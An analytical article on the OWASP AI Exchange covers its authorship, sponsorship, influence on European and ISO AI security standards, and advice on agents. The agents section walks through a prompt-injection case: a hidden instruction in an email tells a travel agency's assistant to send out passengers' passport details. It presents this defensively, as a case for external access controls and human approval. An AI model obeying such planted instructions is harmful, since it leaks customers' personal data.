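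The correction matters because someone who looks for prompt injection among conventional attacks may expect a conventional fix. OWASP's 2026 text describes seven layers of protection and says that none is sufficient alone. The first layer is training and instructing the model to resist manipulation, and the second is filtering its input and output. The other five are meant to limit the harm once an injection has succeeded, for instance by having a person approve critical actions or by giving the system only the access its task requires.

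OWASP also corrected its risk analysis. On the early page, it had told users of generative AI to ignore evasion, but a language model that sorts email can miss a carefully worded spam message just as an older filter can. By August 2025, OWASP based its advice on what the model does and told companies to consider evasion for any model that makes this kind of judgement.

It was less thorough with membership inference. The "low to zero" rating for generative AI had become "typically low to zero" by August 2025, and the rating was still there in October 2026. It is plausible for a model trained on a large part of the internet, where one person's record has little influence. It is much less plausible for a model that a hospital has adapted using a few thousand patient letters. OWASP's detailed section on the attack makes no exception for generative AI, and OWASP warns in its advice on retrieval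 systems that people can use similar queries to find out what is in the documents. A reader who relied on the summary table could therefore dismiss a threat that OWASP takes seriously elsewhere.

OWASP added the privacy text to the Exchange later than the security text. The early Exchange page covered attacks on personal data but referred readers to the Guide for topics such as consent and fairness. Van der Veer's February 2024 slides still credited the Guide for the privacy controls, but the August 2025 edition of the Exchange includes them as section 6. OWASP therefore probably moved the text between those dates.

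The code repository kept the old name. An OWASP project listing (2024) gives it as "ai-security-and-privacy-guide", with the latest change on 12 December 2024. In August 2025 the Exchange's editors were still working in a folder in that repository.

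## Growth and influence on standards, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 OWASP made the Exchange a flagship project, along with its GenAI Security Project, which publishes documents on generative AI security. OWASP gives this status to projects it considers strategically valuable to the organisation and to application security. The Exchange's *AI Security Overview* gives the project's "critical importance" as the reason. Flagship status is OWASP's opinion of its own work, so it is not independent evidence of the project's influence.

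### Who writes it and who pays

The text has grown quickly. The PDF edition of 21 April (OWASP AI Exchange, 2026) had 321 pages, including about ten for the cover and table of contents. Later in the year, OWASP claimed 383 pages on the Exchange's home page, an increase of 19% if it counted in the same way.

The number of authors is less certain. OWASP wrote of "over 70" carefully selected experts in the April PDF and "over 170" in the later overview, but its list of contributors names 83 people from 25 countries. The larger figure probably counts everyone in the authors' group, which has a closed Slack channel. The list credits most people with a particular contribution, and these vary in size, from a Fraunhofer researcher's substantial work on evasion attacks to a redesign of the contributors page. Seventeen people reviewed the draft European standard in summer 2026, and 12 of them have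 no other credit.

Anyone can propose a change to the OWASP AI Exchange through GitHub, but people must apply to become authors. OWASP says it screens applicants, but the contribution page does not list the criteria. Contributors may not advertise commercial products and must disclose any connection to a tool or article they cite. They must also say whether they used AI for a significant part of the work and, if so, for what.

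Three people lead the project. Van der Veer is lead editor, Aruneesh Salhotra handles promotion and fundraising, and Behnaz Karimi is responsible for security testing and training. The main sponsor is Straiker, which sells security products for AI applications. Among other benefits, the OWASP AI Exchange offers sponsors the chance to help develop guidelines, standards and regulations. OWASP credits a Straiker employee with "massive editor work" and with reviewing the European draft. Nothing indicates that this person favoured the company, and others can contribute without paying. Still, OWASP could reassure readers by explaining what sponsors get that other contributors do not.

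### How a contribution becomes part of a standard

OWASP claims to have contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282, the draft European cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on AI security. It contributed as a liaison partner, without a vote.

In outline, the liaison partner submits a passage, and the experts in the working group discuss whether to use it. If they agree to, an editor fits it into the draft, often after shortening it or changing the terms. National standards bodies then comment and vote on the whole draft. A passage can be dropped at any of these steps, so the number of pages contributed measures effort but is a poor guide to how much of the text ends up in the standard.

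Van der Veer founded the Exchange, and according to OWASP, the EU member states elected him co-editor of the European standard. An editor is supposed to record the group's decisions, and the group can overrule him. It is also normal for experts on such committees to have interests of their own. But because he has both roles, his account of the Exchange's influence cannot count as independent confirmation.

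The three standards had reached different stages by late 2026:

| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage | Length of draft | Pages OWASP says it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity for the AI Act | Sent to national bodies for comment and vote on 7 May 2026 | 57 pages | 70 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | AI security | Published on 14 October 2026 | 46 pages (April 2025) | 70 |
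| ISO/IEC 27091 | AI privacy | Final draft registered for approval on 13 July 2026 | 31 pages | No figure given |

The European draft standard, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, was late. Its catalogue record gives August 2025 as the date by which it was due to reach the national bodies, and 12 January 2027 as the publication date. In Germany, the public could comment until 15 July 2026, according to the national standards body, DIN (2026). The standard will gain legal weight only after it is published and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

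CEN and CENELEC (2025) have also shortened the procedure for AI standards, a step they described as exceptional and temporary. If the national bodies approve a draft at this stage, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. If they apply the shorter procedure to prEN 18282, the comments from the Exchange's 17 summer reviewers may have come too late for the first edition.

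The other two rows come from the ISO/IEC project records. Serbia's standards institute lists ISO/IEC (2026) as published, and its record for the ISO/IEC privacy standard is more recent than the one on ISO's website.

### How much of the text survived

The committees must have cut or condensed much of the text OWASP sent, because both drafts are too short to hold all of it. The European draft is 57 pages long, according to DIN (2026), and its requirements take up only about 26 of them. The rest is mostly definitions, explanatory annexes and front matter. The April 2025 draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC (2025), had 46 pages. The examination institute EXIN gives a lower figure for the European contribution, "40+ pages", in *The AI Security Certification that the market will ask for*, its sales page for a certificate based on the Exchange. The two figures may date from different times.

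The European draft is also organised differently from the Exchange, which groups threats by where an attack enters. The draft has chapters on data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and most of them are divided into measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. Both lists come almost word for word from Article 15(5) of the AI Act, so the draft's coverage of data poisoning is not evidence that the Exchange influenced it.

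One of the annexes is better evidence of the Exchange's influence. It recommends three organisational controls that closely match governance controls in the Exchange: an AI management system, good software engineering practice in AI development, and including AI in the organisation's information security management. The second amounts to van der Veer's argument that "AI is just software". But other standards recommend similar things, and the annex is not binding.

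Outsiders can check some of this in the draft, which DIN sells from €149.80, with the opening pages free. The definitions in those pages cite the AI Act and ISO/IEC standards and do not mention OWASP. Two of them, for data poisoning and model theft, come from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so the Exchange could also have influenced the European text through that draft.

Matching passages in the European standard and today's Exchange could have been copied in either direction, because one of the project's tasks for 2026, "EU AI Act Flow Back", was to add its research for the standard to the Exchange. An outsider would need to compare the standard with older versions of the Exchange, which GitHub preserves. To trace what the committee accepted or rejected, they would also need its internal drafts and comments. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around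 development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the problem goes beyond OWASP. On 27 November the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the transparency of the standards organisations' AI work with the European Commission.

ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary on the published international standard, last updated on 31 October 2026, reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page on each. It criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and insiders. The commentary does not mention OWASP. If the Exchange did shape the standard, some of this criticism probably applies to both, since the Exchange is also mainly about attackers.

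### GUARD, a programme for organisations

While the committees worked, the project added more advice on where to start. Its five-step programme is called GUARD, for Govern, Understand, Adapt, Reduce and Demonstrate.

Govern means finding out where the organisation uses AI and deciding who is responsible for it. Understand means working out which threats apply, teaching the engineers about them, and separating the organisation's own tasks from its suppliers'. Adapt means changing existing security testing, purchasing and software development to cover AI. Reduce means giving models less sensitive data and less power to do damage. Demonstrate means showing managers, clients and regulators that the organisation's measures work.

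Most of this is ordinary security management, at least for organisations that do not train their own models, but the last step is the least familiar. OWASP points out that a company can satisfy a conventional security standard largely by having the right controls, whereas under the AI Act it may have to show that it has reduced the risk enough. A company that waits until an inspection to collect this evidence will struggle to reconstruct why it chose one control over another.

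OWASP also repeats advice from van der Veer that is not part of the acronym: consider whether to use AI at all, since removing an unnecessary AI component removes all of its AI risks.

### AI agents as a matter of degree

The other big addition concerns agents, AI systems in which a model can trigger actions without a person approving each one. OWASP treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A camera that opens a door when it recognises a face is "mildly" agentic. A system that also makes plans is more agentic, and one that runs in a loop is more agentic still. The most agentic systems do all of this without any human intervention.

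The scale is useful for showing that agents are not a separate kind of system, but it is a poor guide to danger. OWASP suggests that systems higher on the scale have more impact, yet the door camera could let in a burglar, while a very independent agent that only drafts holiday itineraries can do little harm. The questions OWASP recommends asking about any system are more helpful. They include what harm its actions can do, whether untrusted data gets in, and whether it can send data out.

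Suppose a travel agency has an AI assistant that reads incoming email, looks up bookings and sends replies. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to reply with the passport details of everyone on tomorrow's flight. For the attack to work, the attacker's text has to reach the model, the model has to have access to the passport details, and it has to be able to send them out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the leak.

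The agency could tell the assistant never to reveal other customers' data, but the attacker's instruction might override that. OWASP therefore wants access rules enforced outside the model. For each email, the booking system could give the assistant a temporary key that opens only the sender's booking. The assistant might still request the other passengers' passports, but the booking system would deny access.

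OWASP assumes that some prompt injections will get past training and filtering, and simple arithmetic shows why. If an attacker sends 500 different malicious emails and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. The agency should therefore limit what a successful attack can do. It could allow automatic refunds only to the original payment card and only up to €200, and have an employee approve anything larger.

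These limits have drawbacks. A parent who booked for the whole family under three email addresses will find the assistant less helpful, and employees who approve hundreds of refunds a day may stop reading them. OWASP also admits that the tools for testing whether an agent is secure are still immature. The advice is still sound because a limit in the payment system holds no matter how well the hidden instruction is written.

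### One reference and a top ten

OWASP's other flagship, the GenAI Security Project, instead publishes many separate documents on generative AI. The best known is its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks in software built on language models. OWASP (2026) announced the new edition of the list on 2 September, along with a standard for controlling agents.

In the new list, excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools or permissions than it should have, rose from sixth place to third. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. According to Constantin's *The hardest AI security problems...* (2026), this was the first edition to use recorded incidents. The 6,639 incidents determined a quarter of the ranking, and practitioners' judgement determined the rest.

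The Top 10 ranking is based at least partly on incident data, and the Exchange has no comparable ranking. The data is imperfect because people record only the incidents they notice and are willing to disclose. The Exchange covers far more than the Top 10, which OWASP says is incomplete on purpose. A hospital whose model reads X-rays will find little in a list about language models, but the Exchange explains how an attacker might manipulate the images or steal the training data.

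The two projects therefore compete less than they appear to. The Top 10 suits a developer with an hour to spare, while a security team planning a whole programme will need the Exchange. Their advice on agents also agrees. Steve Wilson, who co-led the Top 10, recommends enforcing permissions between the model and other systems and requiring human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. This agreement is not fully independent, because his co-lead, Rock Lambros, has also contributed to the Exchange.

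### The SANS guidelines and the certificate

The same is true of the Exchange's partnership with the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same eight categories of control as the Exchange and refers readers to it throughout. Like the Exchange, it advises against relying on a model to enforce access rights. Its 24 authors include Van der Veer and Chris Cochran of SANS, who led the Exchange's work on agents in 2026. The guidelines are therefore good evidence that a respected organisation finds the Exchange's framework useful, but not an outside review of it.

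EXIN runs the AI Security Professional certificate and launched the exam on 3 September 2026 with a press release, *Who in your organization is qualified to secure your AI?* (2026). Van der Veer developed the course material. EXIN says that it developed the certificate independently and that OWASP does not endorse individual certification providers.

Candidates answer 40 multiple-choice questions in 90 minutes without notes, and need 26 correct answers to pass. According to EXIN's *Preparation Guide* (2026), threats account for 37.5% of the exam and controls for 27.5%. The rest covers organising AI security (15%), privacy and compliance (12.5%), and testing (7.5%). If the number of questions matches these weights, threats and controls together make up 26 questions, so a candidate who answered all of them correctly could pass without a correct answer on privacy or testing. Agents and threat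 modelling share a topic worth 5%, or two questions.

Some exam questions require candidates to apply their knowledge to a described situation, so the exam tests more than definitions. But because it is multiple choice, it cannot show whether someone can find a weakness in a real system. The exam is based on the April 2026 text, which the Exchange's editors have since changed. EXIN concedes on its sales page that employers do not yet know the certificate as well as older certificates.

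### Is it the consensus, or the standard?

Under its charter, the Exchange aims to drive standards without setting one. OWASP makes two claims for the Exchange that go beyond that charter. The first is that it "represents the consensus on AI security and privacy".

The case for this claim is that anyone can contribute, the authors are screened experts, and the project works with other institutions to align their advice. These strengths make it less likely that the text contains one person's eccentric opinions. But in formal standards work, consensus means that nobody with an important stake has a serious, sustained objection, and committees have procedures for checking this. OWASP describes no such procedure for the Exchange, so if two authors disagree about a control, readers cannot tell whether one persuaded the other or the editor decided.

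The contributors are not a representative group either. OWASP gives a country for 65 of the 83 contributors it lists. Of these, 27 are in the United States and none are in China. OWASP also reports "ongoing collaboration and alignment" with organisations such as the US standards agency NIST and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA. This does not make up for the lack of representation, because OWASP does not say what each organisation has agreed to. Its roadmap for 2026 still included closing gaps between the Exchange and NIST's framework.

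Even close partners differ in emphasis. OWASP reminds organisations that they can avoid AI's risks by leaving it out, while Abugharbia and colleagues title one section "The Biggest Risk of AI Is Not Using AI". The two positions are compatible, since a company can adopt AI in general and still leave it out of a particular product, but a manager who read only one might decide differently. The cover of the April PDF has a more defensible wording, "the closest publicly available alignment of global expert consensus", although supporting that claim would also require a comparison with other guides.

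The second claim is that the Exchange is "effectively and informally" the standard in AI security. EXIN goes further and calls it an "open standard". The claim depends on how many people rely on the Exchange, because a text can become a standard in practice without a committee's approval.

The evidence for adoption is limited. OWASP publishes endorsements from security managers and engineers at Dutch Railways, Peloton and Lenovo. The Lenovo engineer describes using the Exchange to map attacks and develop tests. The other two mostly praise its approach and its work on standards. OWASP chose these statements for its website, and they don't show how many companies use the Exchange or whether it has made their systems safer. SANS and EXIN have built on the Exchange, but they work with its founder.

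The Exchange has one clear advantage over a formal standard, which is speed. Its editors can add a new attack within days, while ISO/IEC began work on 27090 in 2022 and published it four years later. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, written while the standard was awaiting publication, complains about the tedium and risks of ISO's slow processes. The European draft defines prompt injection but has only about a page on threats to generative AI, so even companies that follow it will need more detailed guidance. They could get that from the Exchange, but also from the GenAI Security Project or NIST. To show that the Exchange is already the standard in practice, OWASP would need evidence from outside the project, such as contracts that require suppliers to follow it or audits that use its list of controls.
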